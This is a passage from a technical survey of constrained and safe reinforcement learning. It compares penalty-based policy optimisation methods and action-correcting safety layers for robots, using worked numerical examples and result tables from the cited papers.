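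For the toy robot with the clean detour, λ* is 0.6 and the penalised return is 400 + 600p − κ·max(0, 1,000p − 25). For any κ above 0.6, this return peaks at exactly p = 0.025, a policy that no fixed penalty on cost itself could single out. At κ = 0.6, every p from 0.025 to 1 scores 415, so always taking the shortcut (p = 1) ties with the constrained optimum. This tie contradicts Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which allows κ = λ*. The convex proof by Milosevic and colleagues requires κ > λ*.

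The sharp corner at the limit is essential. A squared penalty, (κ/2)c², has zero slope there, so the toy robot would settle at a violation of 0.6/κ, which reaches zero only as κ goes to infinity. CSPO also uses a squared penalty, but combines it with a Lagrange multiplier.

### Choosing the weight

With κ below 0.6, the toy robot takes the shortcut at every step and its cost is 1,000. In the two-parameter running example, the policy starts 0.3 over the limit. It follows g − κb, so its cost also falls only if κ exceeds 0.6. With κ = 1, a full step is (−0.089, 0.179), which lowers cost by 0.089 and raises reward by the same amount. The policy returns to the limit in four updates and gains reward throughout. With κ = 20, the first step is (−0.200, 0.008), almost the same as CPO's recovery step.

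When the cost gradient is flat, at b = (0.01, 0), the threshold for the penalty weight rises to 60. P3O's default weight of 20 is below this, so every update would raise cost. With a weight of 100, the policy gets back within the limit in about 335 updates, compared with 150 for CPO. It gains about 30 units of reward on the way, whereas CPO's policy loses 18.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for tuning by rescaling the estimated advantages to roughly a standard normal distribution, which lets them use κ = 20 across tasks. Alternatively, κ can start low and grow by a constant factor at each gradient step, up to a cap.

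An excessive penalty weight κ causes other problems. Zhang and colleagues bound the error from using the old policy's states, and this bound is proportional to (1 + κn)√δ for n constraints. With one constraint, raising κ from 1 to 20 makes the bound 10.5 times larger. *CSPO* also criticises large penalty weights for amplifying gradient errors.

Noise also makes the penalty inexact in practice. Near the limit, the penalty is active only in batches whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. If P is the share of such batches, the toy robot's average slope is 600 − 1,000κP, and with small gradient steps it settles where P = 0.6/κ. For κ = 20, it settles where only 3% of batches show a violation, which with 50 episodes per batch means a true cost of about 23.7. For κ = 1, 60% of batches show a violation and the robot settles slightly over the limit, even though κ exceeds λ*. This may explain some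 of the wide margins that P3O kept in the comparison with C-TRPO.

### Where the proof stops

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian. This is true over the set of all policies, because the problem is linear in occupancy measures, but it can fail when the set is restricted to policies a network can represent.

Suppose a single parameter θ runs from 0 to 5 and reward equals θ. Cost also equals θ at first but levels off at 2, as it might for a robot that already spends all its time in a hazard zone. The limit is 1. At the limit, each unit of extra cost brings one unit of reward, so λ* is 1. A weight of κ = 2 is larger than λ* but still favours θ = 5, which has a penalised reward of 5 − 2 = 3, over θ = 1, which scores 1. To prevent this, κ would have to exceed 4, the largest ratio of extra reward to violation among the unsafe policies.

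With κ = 2, the result again depends on the starting point. A run that starts below θ = 2 ends at the limit, but one that starts above 2 has no cost gradient and climbs to 5 at any finite weight.

The theorem also doesn't cover infeasible subproblems, which have no constrained solution for the penalty to reproduce. There, κ only sets the balance between recovery and reward. The penalty can still be useful when the limit is unattainable, as with the toy robot's costly detour. In that example, CPO stays in recovery forever, while P3O can keep training any parameter that raises reward without affecting cost.

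### P3O's own tests

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other methods, using five seeds. Each cell gives return and cost.

| Task | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle (limit 50) | 254 / 46.2 | 214 / 57.7 | 190 / 27.7 | 232 / 34.5 |
| Point-Gather (limit 0.5) | 4.57 / 0.51 | 3.11 / 0.73 | 3.49 / 0.48 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

P3O earned the most on both tasks and ended close to the limit, very slightly over it in Point-Gather.

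In a navigation task with two limits, 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars, training began with an infeasible policy. The untrained robot broke the hazard limit because small hazards surrounded the starting area, but it moved too aimlessly to hit many pillars. Pillars became a danger only once it had learned to move fast. By the end of training, P3O kept the robot within both limits.

### Barriers that continue past the limit

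P3O's penalty is zero until the policy breaks the limit. A logarithmic barrier rises as the policy nears the limit, but is undefined once the limit is broken. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two with a penalty that is logarithmic until the margin is very small and linear from there on. Its method, PCPO, shares an acronym with the unrelated Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization.

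With the barrier parameter t used for IPO, the preemptive penalty is:

- −(1/t)·log m, if the margin m is at least 1/t²
- t·c + (1/t)·(1 + 2 log t), if the margin is smaller or the policy is over the limit

The two pieces meet with the same value and slope. The effective multiplier is 1/(t·m) inside the limit, as in IPO, but it stops growing once it reaches t.

The parameter t therefore sets both the bias inside the limit and the strength of the pull back from outside it. At t = 1, the toy robot settles at a cost of 23.3, as with an ordinary barrier, and it also returns to within the limit if it starts at a cost of 100. At t = 0.5, the multiplier never exceeds 0.5, so the robot always takes the shortcut. So t has to exceed λ*, the same threshold as for P3O's weight. Any smoothed logarithmic barrier with a finite maximum slope needs that slope to exceed λ*.

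Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for actions that strongly affect cost when the policy is near the limit. The published formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises cost can get the same bonus as one that lowers it. In a preprint of the same paper, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the bonus only when the policy is moving towards lower cost. The bonus adds a term to the n/t bound on lost reward.

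They also state that, from any starting policy, the method has a lower total violation than Lagrangian methods, and that the gap grows as training goes on. This can't hold in general, because a Lagrangian run that never breaks the limit has a total violation of zero.

The experiments used six seeds and set each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO policy. Each cell again gives return and cost.

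| Task (limit) | Preemptive penalty | IPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,307 / 259 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,785 / 295 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,444 / 467 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,303 / 515 |

The preemptive penalty stayed within every limit and had the highest return of any method that did so, including four others not shown here. But these limits are 10 to 19 times the usual 25, and the walking robots probably started within them, so the results provide little evidence about the linear part of the penalty.

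P2BPO, which Dey, Dasgupta and Dey published in 2024, has a "permeable" barrier that a policy can cross with a finite penalty. As Milosevic and colleagues describe it, P2BPO replaces P3O's max(0, x) with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). The slope of softplus is close to 0 well inside the limit, ½ at the limit and close to 1 far outside. Without a separate weight, the penalty's slope never reaches 1, so the penalty is too weak for any task where λ* is 1 or more.

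### C3PO: a limit that recedes

A barrier fixed at the limit stops the policy short of the optimum. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic and colleagues avoid this by moving the penalty's corner as the policy advances. Their algorithm, C3PO, maximises

surrogate reward − κ·max(0, a − min(m, w·m)), with w between 0 and 1

While the policy is safe, the penalty starts only when the predicted rise in cost exceeds a fraction w of the remaining margin. With w = 0.05, a margin of 25 allows a rise of 1.25. If every update uses its full allowance, the margin halves in about 14 updates and falls to 1 after about 63. The margin never reaches zero, but the policy can get arbitrarily close to the limit.

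This rule approximates C-TRPO. For a rise in cost, a cap on C-TRPO's barrier term amounts to a cap on the share of the margin used. A share of 5% corresponds to a barrier term of about 0.0013, whereas C-TRPO with δ = 0.01 could use 13.5% of the margin in one update. C3PO limits the KL divergence separately, through PPO's clipping. In the running example, the two algorithms take similar steps if C3PO solves its update exactly:

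| Margin | C-TRPO step | C3PO step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.119, 0.160) | (0.120, 0.160) |
| 1 | (0.066, 0.177) | (0.050, 0.194) |
| 0.3 | (0.012, 0.196) | (0.015, 0.199) |
| 0.1 | (0.001, 0.199) | (0.005, 0.200) |

Unlike C-TRPO's quadratic approximation, C3PO leaves decreases in cost unrestricted.

The name refers to the central path of barrier solutions. For a finite problem with exact gradients and very small steps, C-TRPO's policy at time t is the one that maximises

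J(π) − (1/t)·D_C(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and D_C is C-TRPO's distance. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward distance from π₀.) Early on, the distance term keeps the policy well inside the limits, so that it doesn't reach the boundary too early, and as t grows the term fades.

Once the policy is over the limit, m is negative, so min(m, w·m) equals m and the penalty becomes κ·max(0, c + a), the same as P3O's. The central path exists only inside the safe set, so it can't guide the policy outside it. P3O's rule also targets the limit itself, so a policy that starts unsafe may enter the safe set with almost no margin, and 5% of that margin leaves little room to move. C3PO is meant to prevent this early arrival at the boundary.

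### C3PO's results

Milosevic and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. C3PO used w = 0.05 and κ = 30, with a linear schedule for κ. Each cell gives final return and cost.

| Task | C3PO | P3O | P2BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,122 / 21.2 | 3,269 / 32.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 3,020 / 27.0 | 2,928 / 26.0 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 | 5,293 / 1.5 |
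| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 1,573 / 13.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 15.7 / 5.5 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 1.1 / 43.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 25.9 / 39.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 6.1 / 125 |

C3PO and P3O each met the limit on six of the eight tasks, so C3PO's stricter rule didn't increase the number of compliant tasks. They shared one failure; C3PO's other was on PointGoal and P3O's was on HalfCheetah. C3PO improved on P3O most clearly in RacecarCircle and PointPush, where P3O was safe but earned very little reward. P2BPO broke the limit on five tasks, and Milosevic and colleagues suggest its missing weight may be the reason.

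C3PO exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin on two tasks. On PointGoal, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 50.7, so C3PO removed only half of the excess over the limit. The next table gives other methods' results on the same two tasks, from Milosevic and colleagues' runs and the later runs for *CSPO*. EPO is another penalty method, in which a separate network sets the penalty weight.

| Method | CarButton, C3PO paper | CarButton, *CSPO* | PointGoal, C3PO paper | PointGoal, *CSPO* |
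|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 1.1 / 34.0 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
| CPO | 1.1 / 33.5 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.3 / 39.2 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | −1.2 / 23.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 6.1 / 21.8 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
| EPO | – | 0.1 / 24.2 | – | 20.2 / 24.6 |
| CSPO | – | 0.7 / 23.4 | – | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CSPO met both limits, so both are attainable, and on PointGoal it also matched C3PO's return. On CarButton, unconstrained PPO earned 18.2 and no method that met the limit earned more than 0.7, so meeting the limit there seems to require giving up nearly all reward. The figures for PPO-Lagrangian also differ widely between the two sets of runs, so small gaps between methods from different papers are weak evidence of a real difference.

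On PointGoal, P3O used the same penalty as C3PO outside the limit, with a recommended weight of 20, and finished at 17.1, so this penalty can bring a policy back within the limit on that task. That makes it harder to blame infeasible starts for C3PO's result. Such starts are probably more common in navigation tasks, and they remove the feature that distinguishes C3PO from P3O, but Milosevic and colleagues don't report starting costs.

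C3PO's schedule for κ may be one cause, since a low weight early in training would let an unsafe policy optimise reward first. The two programs may also scale cost differently, which could have a similar effect. Running C3PO with w = 1 and the same schedule would help separate these explanations, because w = 1 turns C3PO into P3O. P3O also failed on CarButton, so the shared rule is a more plausible cause there.

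### FCPO: a penalty with an adaptive weight

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), by Sun and colleagues, uses the same exact-penalty term inside a trust region but doesn't apply the full weight κ at once. It solves each update with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier pieces and solves them in turn, using a multiplier to keep their solutions consistent.

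FCPO introduces a slack variable s and requires c + a + s = 0. A negative s is a predicted violation and incurs the penalty κ·max(0, −s). On each batch of data, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy with s and λ fixed, adding a squared penalty of weight K for any mismatch in c + a + s = 0.
2. Choose the best s for that policy.
3. Add K·(c + a + s) to λ.

The second step has a simple solution. Inserting it into the third gives

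λ ← min(κ, max(0, λ + K·(c + a)))

This is the plain Lagrangian update with a ceiling of κ, but it runs several times per batch on predicted costs. For the toy robot at a cost of 100, one pass with K = 0.01 raises λ from 0 to 0.75 if the policy has not yet moved, which is enough to start lowering the cost. Sun and colleagues note that the policy step also responds to the current violation and to its change, much like a PID controller.

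They state that, with a large enough κ, the violation never rises from one update to the next, whatever the starting policy. This applies to a theoretical version that, like CPO's guaranteed update, includes worst-case error terms and takes very small steps. Even then, the violation may never reach zero. For the practical version, the bound on the new cost is CPO's bound plus any violation that remains in the solution.

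In the final evaluation, FCPO met the cost limit of 25 on six of eight tasks and exceeded it on PointGoal (29.8) and CarGoal (31.4). On Swimmer, its reward was 147 at a cost of 19.4, while CPO's was 39 at a cost of 26.7. The policies were trained with a single seed and tested with ten, so the spread across test seeds doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

The comparison with P3O is shaky. P3O's entries for CarCircle are identical to CPO's, which looks like a copying error. On Humanoid, P3O has a cost of 286, compared with 4.2 in Milosevic and colleagues' runs.

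Sun and colleagues also varied κ from 5 to 40. Returns and costs changed little on most tasks, as expected if λ settles below the ceiling. The cost stayed between 27 and 34 on PointGoal and close to 30 on CarGoal, so a heavier penalty evidently doesn't solve FCPO's problem on those tasks. Sun and colleagues blame sparse rewards and randomly generated obstacles, which make it hard for any of the methods to generalise to new layouts.

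## Safety layers: correcting each action before it is taken

The methods so far limit an average. Under its best feasible policy, the toy robot enters the hazard zone on 2.5% of steps, and this can happen at any step. That is tolerable when the harm is mild, but a cooling system that must never overheat needs a limit that holds at every step.

A safety layer, also called a safety filter, enforces such a limit by changing actions instead of policies. The policy proposes an action, and the layer predicts the action's effect. If the predicted effect breaks the limit, the layer substitutes the nearest action that meets it. Even a randomly initialised policy can act safely this way from its first step, without a recovery phase. But the layer's own subproblem can be infeasible, because in some states no available action meets the limit.

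### A linear model and a projection

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built a safety layer for physical systems with measurable safety signals, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. The current signal is z, its limit is d and the proposed action is a. A small neural network takes the state as input and outputs a vector b, the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action. The predicted next signal is z + bᵀa. The network learns from logged transitions, which can come from an unknown policy.

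The layer looks for the action a* closest to a that satisfies z + bᵀa* ≤ d. With one limit, the solution is

a* = a − λb, with λ = max(0, (z + bᵀa − d) / bᵀb)

PCPO's L2 projection does the same for a whole policy.

Suppose the signal is 0.5, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is (2, 0) and the policy proposes (0.6, 0.3). The predicted next signal is 1.7, which is 0.7 above the limit. So λ = 0.7/4 = 0.175, and the layer lowers the first component by 0.35. The corrected action is (0.25, 0.3), which gives a predicted signal of 1. The second component doesn't change because it doesn't affect the signal.

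With several limits, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is correct if at most one limit is active at a time, as when a robot is close to a single wall. It can fail in a corner, where two limits may be active at once. If the proposed action also exceeded a second limit by 0.1, with a sensitivity of (0, 1), the second λ would be 0.1 and the layer would not apply the second correction. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no trouble in their tasks.

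### When no action is enough

Now suppose the signal is 3.2 and each component of the action must lie between −1 and 1. The lowest signal the robot can reach in one step is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, so no action meets the limit and the projection is infeasible.

The formula doesn't account for this because it ignores the bounds on actions, so it returns (−1.1, 0.3), which the robot can't execute. If the hardware clips −1.1 to −1, the signal falls to 1.2, after which any action with a first component of −0.1 or less brings it within the limit. Clipping happens to give the best available action here.

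Clipping can also cause a violation that the robot could have avoided. Suppose the signal is 2, its limit is 1, the sensitivity is (2, 2) and the proposal is (−0.9, 0.9). The formula gives (−1.15, 0.65), which the hardware clips to (−1, 0.65), and the predicted signal is 1.3. The action (−1, 0.5) would have met the limit, but the layer needs a solver that accounts for the hardware bounds to find it.

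Dalal and colleagues assume that a feasible correction exists. They argue that this is reasonable for systems whose actions have mostly short-term effects, provided the designer sets the limit with some slack. A later extension to teams of agents, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, adds a way to handle cases where no feasible correction exists.

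### Balls and spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a target inside an interval or a cube. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, it controls the thrust of a ship that must reach a target without touching the walls. An episode ends as soon as the ball or ship breaks a constraint.

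For each task, the sensitivity networks were first trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions. The layer also had tighter limits than the task required. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship had a buffer of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1.

With the safety layer, no run in any task violated a constraint. The main alternative was to subtract a penalty from the reward near the walls, but a significant share of episodes still ended in violations at all six penalty-zone widths tested. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only method that learned a reasonable policy. Without it, too many episodes ended in crashes before the ship reached the only reward.

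The count of zero violations covers only the reinforcement learning. The random episodes used to train the networks also ended when they violated a constraint, so some presumably crashed. In an industrial application, these data would come from the logs of an existing controller. The buffer also helped keep the count at zero, because the layer could fail to enforce its own limit without causing a recorded violation.

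### States from which violation is unavoidable

A fixed buffer is enough if it covers the distance a robot needs to stop. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a line it must not cross and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, so if it is still moving at that speed 1.5 metres from the line, it is within the limit but will end up 0.5 metres past the line even if it brakes as hard as it can. A layer that predicts only one step ahead would intervene far too late.

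A state is infeasible if every policy that starts there eventually breaks the limit, and feasible if at least one policy never does. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also defines the feasible set of a particular policy as the states from which that policy stays safe. A state outside that set may still be safe under a better policy.

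The reachability value makes this measurable. Let h(s) be the amount by which state s breaks the limit, negative if the state is safe. Then

V(s) = min over policies of the largest h along the future path

A state is feasible exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. In the braking example, h is the distance past the line. V is 0.5 if the robot is 1.5 metres from the line, and −1 if it is 3 metres away, since it can stop with a metre to spare.

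To judge single actions, one uses the corresponding action value:

Q(s,a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}

Here s′ is the next state. This value function keeps the worst cost instead of adding costs up, as ordinary value functions do. An action with Q ≤ 0 leaves at least one safe continuation. If a safety layer used the exact Q and allowed only such actions, a robot that started in a feasible state would always have an admissible action.

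Classical solvers compute V on a grid of states, which is impractical for robots with many joints. Learned versions usually add a discount factor, and Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train towards a target of this form:

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V(s′)}

Discounting can hide an unavoidable violation that is many steps away. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 0.5 at the violation. With γ = 0.99, the value is negative when the violation is more than 40 steps away, so the state looks feasible. Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 for safe states and 25 for violations. With the same discount, this would keep the value positive up to about 320 steps before the violation.

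It is also hard to tell from experience which states are feasible. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* that a safe run in a deterministic system proves its starting state was feasible, but a crash doesn't prove the start was infeasible, because the policy may have been at fault. Training on the worst possible starts doesn't help if they include cases such as a car at high speed in an extreme snowstorm, where every policy crashes and there is nothing to learn. Their method estimates the feasible starts during training and concentrates on the difficult ones among them. In simulated robot tasks, its policies were safe from over 50% more of the challenging starts than those of the best earlier method.

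### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often use a simpler condition than the reachability value. A control barrier function B is zero or positive in safe states, and the controller must choose actions that satisfy

B(s′) ≥ (1 − η)·B(s), with η between 0 and 1

The barrier condition limits how far the barrier value can fall at each step to a fraction η of its current value. With η = 0.1, a value of 1 can fall to 0.9 in one step, then to 0.81, but never below zero. C3PO applies the same rule to expected cost, from one policy update to the next. If the condition is linear in the action, finding the nearest action that satisfies it is a quadratic program (QP), which a computer can solve hundreds of times per second.

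The distance to the line is not a good barrier by itself, because it ignores speed. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a condition for position limits that includes speed. In its fastest version without overshoot, it is

acceleration ≤ −k·speed + (k²/4)·distance

With k = 2, the condition limits the acceleration of the robot from the braking example to at most −1 when it is 3 metres from the line, which is its full braking power. If the robot follows the condition from there, it never has to brake harder and never crosses the line. At 1.5 metres the condition requires an acceleration of at most −2.5, so the QP is infeasible, as it should be.

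At 2.5 metres the condition requires a deceleration of 1.5, and the QP is infeasible again, although the robot could still stop in 2 metres. So an infeasible QP does not prove that the state is infeasible. A larger k doesn't fix this. With k = 3 the QP is feasible at 2.5 metres, but if the robot brakes only as hard as the condition requires, it will need a deceleration of 1.1 a little over half a second later.

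*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines a barrier condition with a formula like that of Dalal and colleagues. It learns a safety value that covers more than the next step, then approximates it with a linear function near the proposed action. The correction is again a closed-form projection.

### Models that fail where the policy goes

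All of these filters depend on a model of what actions do. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, learned such models from data and added a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the prediction errors. The margin achieved this coverage on data from the policy that had collected the training set, but coverage fell as low as 3% on the policies that reinforcement learning later produced.

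They traced the problem to the training data. The policy that collected the data had chosen nearly the same action whenever it was in the same state, so the model couldn't separate the effect of the action from that of the state. For one of a quadrotor's four motors, the estimated effect had the wrong sign, and a filter with that error would push the motor in the wrong direction. Adding more random variation to the actions restored coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. Dalal and colleagues had similarly found in 2018 that when they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions improved but the safety layer got worse.

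To keep the QP solvable, Kushwaha and Biron let the filter break a constraint, with a penalty proportional to the shortfall. This is an exact penalty, like P3O's, so if its weight is large enough, the filter breaks a constraint only when it can't satisfy all of them. If the barrier value is already negative, the filter only has to stop it from falling further, so it doesn't bring the robot back within the limit.

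They also propose calculating, before training, the ratio of the largest change the actions can make in one step to the safety margin. In the earlier numerical example, the largest change to the signal is 2 in either direction. If the ratio is below 2, the filter may often be too weak to meet its constraint. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, since the filter worked on one task with a ratio of 1.38 and failed on another with a ratio of 0.91.

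On six control tasks with five seeds each, no episode violated a constraint that the filter protected. With the filter, walking robots still exceeded their velocity limit on up to 2.4% of steps.

### A quadratic program on a humanoid robot

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their barrier-based QP as a filter around already trained policies on two real robots, a Kinova arm with seven joints and the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19. One version of the filter, TorqueTask, stays as close as possible to the joint torques the policy requests. The other, FDTask, stays close to the accelerations those torques would produce.

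The filter eliminated violations on the arm. On the real humanoid, it left the following violations per second:

| Limit | Policy alone | With TorqueTask | With FDTask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Almost all the improvement was in torque, which a simple cap could also have limited. Velocity violations fell only slightly with TorqueTask and rose with FDTask. In simulation, where the model matches the robot, both versions removed every violation. The real H1 weighed over 8 kg more than its official model specified, and the corrected model was still imperfect.

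The QP became infeasible only in simulated tests on uneven terrain, when a severe disturbance made several constraints conflict. This happened in about 5% of cases with TorqueTask and about 11% with FDTask. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks. Damping replaces the policy's command with torques that oppose the current joint motion until the QP is feasible again. Rollback temporarily returns control to the original policy, with a cap on torque.

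Over 200 trials per controller, all from the same set of randomised starts, the choice of fallback made no significant difference to how long the robot survived (p > 0.08 in every comparison). Median survival was 10 to 11 seconds for all controllers and the median paired differences were below 0.35 seconds, although only rollback ever lasted the full 60 seconds.

This is fairly good evidence that the fallbacks are interchangeable for survival on this terrain. It is weaker evidence about safety during the infeasible moments, because neither fallback enforces the position, velocity or collision limits, and survival time doesn't measure how badly the robot breaks them. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest giving position and collision limits priority over torque and velocity limits, much as Andrews and colleagues ranked the constraints of their simulated car.

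### Choosing the least harmful action

A filter can also handle feasible and infeasible states with a single rule. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn the reachability value Q and train a network to output the corrected action a* that minimises

‖a* − a‖² + κ·max(0, Q(s,a*) + a small margin)

If some action meets the limit and κ is large enough, the minimum is the usual projection. If no action meets the limit, the second term is always active and a large κ leads to the action with the lowest predicted harm. In the earlier numerical example, with Q as the predicted excess over the limit and no margin, any κ of at least 0.35 gives the projected action (0.25, 0.3). In the infeasible case, any κ of at least 1.6 gives (−1, 0.3). In general, the chosen action's predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/κ, where D is the largest distance between two actions.

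Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep clear of a protected region representing a person. While walking, it had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. When a push was too strong to resist, it stopped balancing and fell away from the protected region, though the reward had no term for this. Both the value and the filter are learned approximations, so these measured results do not guarantee safety.

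### What projection does to learning

A safety layer can stall the policy's learning. In the numerical example, the layer lowers any first component above 0.25 to 0.25, so proposals of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 have identical consequences. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Its effect depends on how the layer and the learning algorithm are combined.

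If the layer is part of the environment, the algorithm learns the value of the proposed action. This value is flat above 0.25, so its gradient is zero there. If the layer is part of the policy, the algorithm computes gradients through the projection, which multiplies them by

I − bbᵀ/(bᵀb)

where I is the identity matrix. With b = (2, 0), this keeps the second component of the gradient and deletes the first.

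Neither case matters if the best safe action lies at the limit, because the robot already executes it. But if the best first component is −0.5, a policy that proposes 0.6 keeps executing 0.25 and gets no signal to move towards −0.5.

Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to be worse with the layer inside the policy than with it in the environment. With the layer in the environment, the learned value function is rarely perfectly flat, so its errors can leave some gradient. With the layer in the policy, the projection always removes a direction from the gradient. Their experiments with TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action, support this expectation. The two arrangements did about equally well on a pendulum, but the layer in the environment did better on a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management task. Several runs with the layer in the policy never converged.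 For algorithms that sample random actions and learn only the value of states, the two arrangements produce identical updates.

Some filters switch to a fixed fallback action instead of the nearest safe one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the executed action then doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient vanishes in every direction. The paper proposes a smooth transition between the policy and the fallback.

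### Restoring the gradient

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty of w‖a − a*‖² from the reward. With w = 1, the penalty for proposing 0.6 is 0.35², or about 0.12, and its slope pushes the policy back towards 0.25. Kushwaha and Biron found that aliasing stalled 4 of 10 training runs and that such a penalty removed the stalls, while training the value function on executed actions instead did not.

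If the layer is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the gradient direction that the projection removes. One alternative is to add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, but this only moves proposed actions back to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also train a separate critic to predict total future penalties. The critic's gradient doesn't pass through the projection, so it can move the policy into the interior of the safe set and away from states where later corrections are likely.

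With these additions, at least one of the two improved versions matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task with TD3. This comparison slightly favours the layer inside the policy, because only the better of its two versions counted on each task. Putting the layer inside the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computation. The separate critic did better where safety and performance agreed, as in balancing, while the direct loss did better in navigation, where the best path runs close to obstacles.

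The penalty reintroduces a weight that someone has to choose. On the pendulum, a large weight w in the environment version reduced performance considerably. A different mapping can avoid the penalty. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that projection can leave training stuck indefinitely and compares it with a "ray mask", which shrinks the range of actions towards a safe centre. The ray mask keeps different proposed actions different after correction, but it also changes actions that were already safe.

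### From an average limit to a limit on each action

Safety layers can also enforce an ordinary limit on expected cost over a whole run. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) does this with a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. The function turns the overall limit into a separate limit in each state.

The method starts from a baseline policy π_B with a margin m = d − J_C(π_B). In every state, the new policy may choose an action whose expected future cost exceeds that of the baseline's action by at most

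(1 − γ)·m

The total cost then rises by at most m and stays within the limit, which follows from the exact cost formula in the discussion of CPO. Setting a limit in every state also removes the error that CPO makes by averaging over the old policy's states. Chow and colleagues show that averaging their limits over visited states recovers CPO's constraint.

For the toy robot at p = 0.02, spreading the margin of 5 evenly over 1,000 steps allows an extra cost of 0.005 per step. The robot can therefore raise p to 0.025, which brings its true cost to exactly 25. In other tasks, an even spread is conservative because it allows the same extra cost in states where that cost would bring a lot of reward as in states where it would bring none.

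The layer enforces the limits by approximating the expected future cost with a linear function around the baseline's action, then projecting the proposed action onto the allowed region. The formula is almost the same as Dalal and colleagues', but uses future cost instead of the next safety signal. After each update, the new policy becomes the baseline.

The method must start from a safe baseline. If the baseline is over the limit, m is negative, and the new policy has to improve on the baseline by a fixed amount in every state, which is impossible wherever the baseline already takes the safest action. Errors in the learned values can also produce an unsafe policy during training. For these cases, Chow and colleagues add a safeguard update much like CPO's recovery step. They state that the practical algorithms have no provable safety guarantee.

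In simulated tasks with ten seeds, projecting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting the policy's parameters. But in a navigation task that limited the total energy of collisions, every algorithm ended over the limit. Chow and colleagues still ran one of the policies on a real Fetch robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people.

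These experiments provide little evidence about unsafe starts. In Point-Gather, the limits of 2 and 4 bombs per episode were well above the number a randomly initialised policy collects, so those runs probably began with the safe baseline that the method needs.
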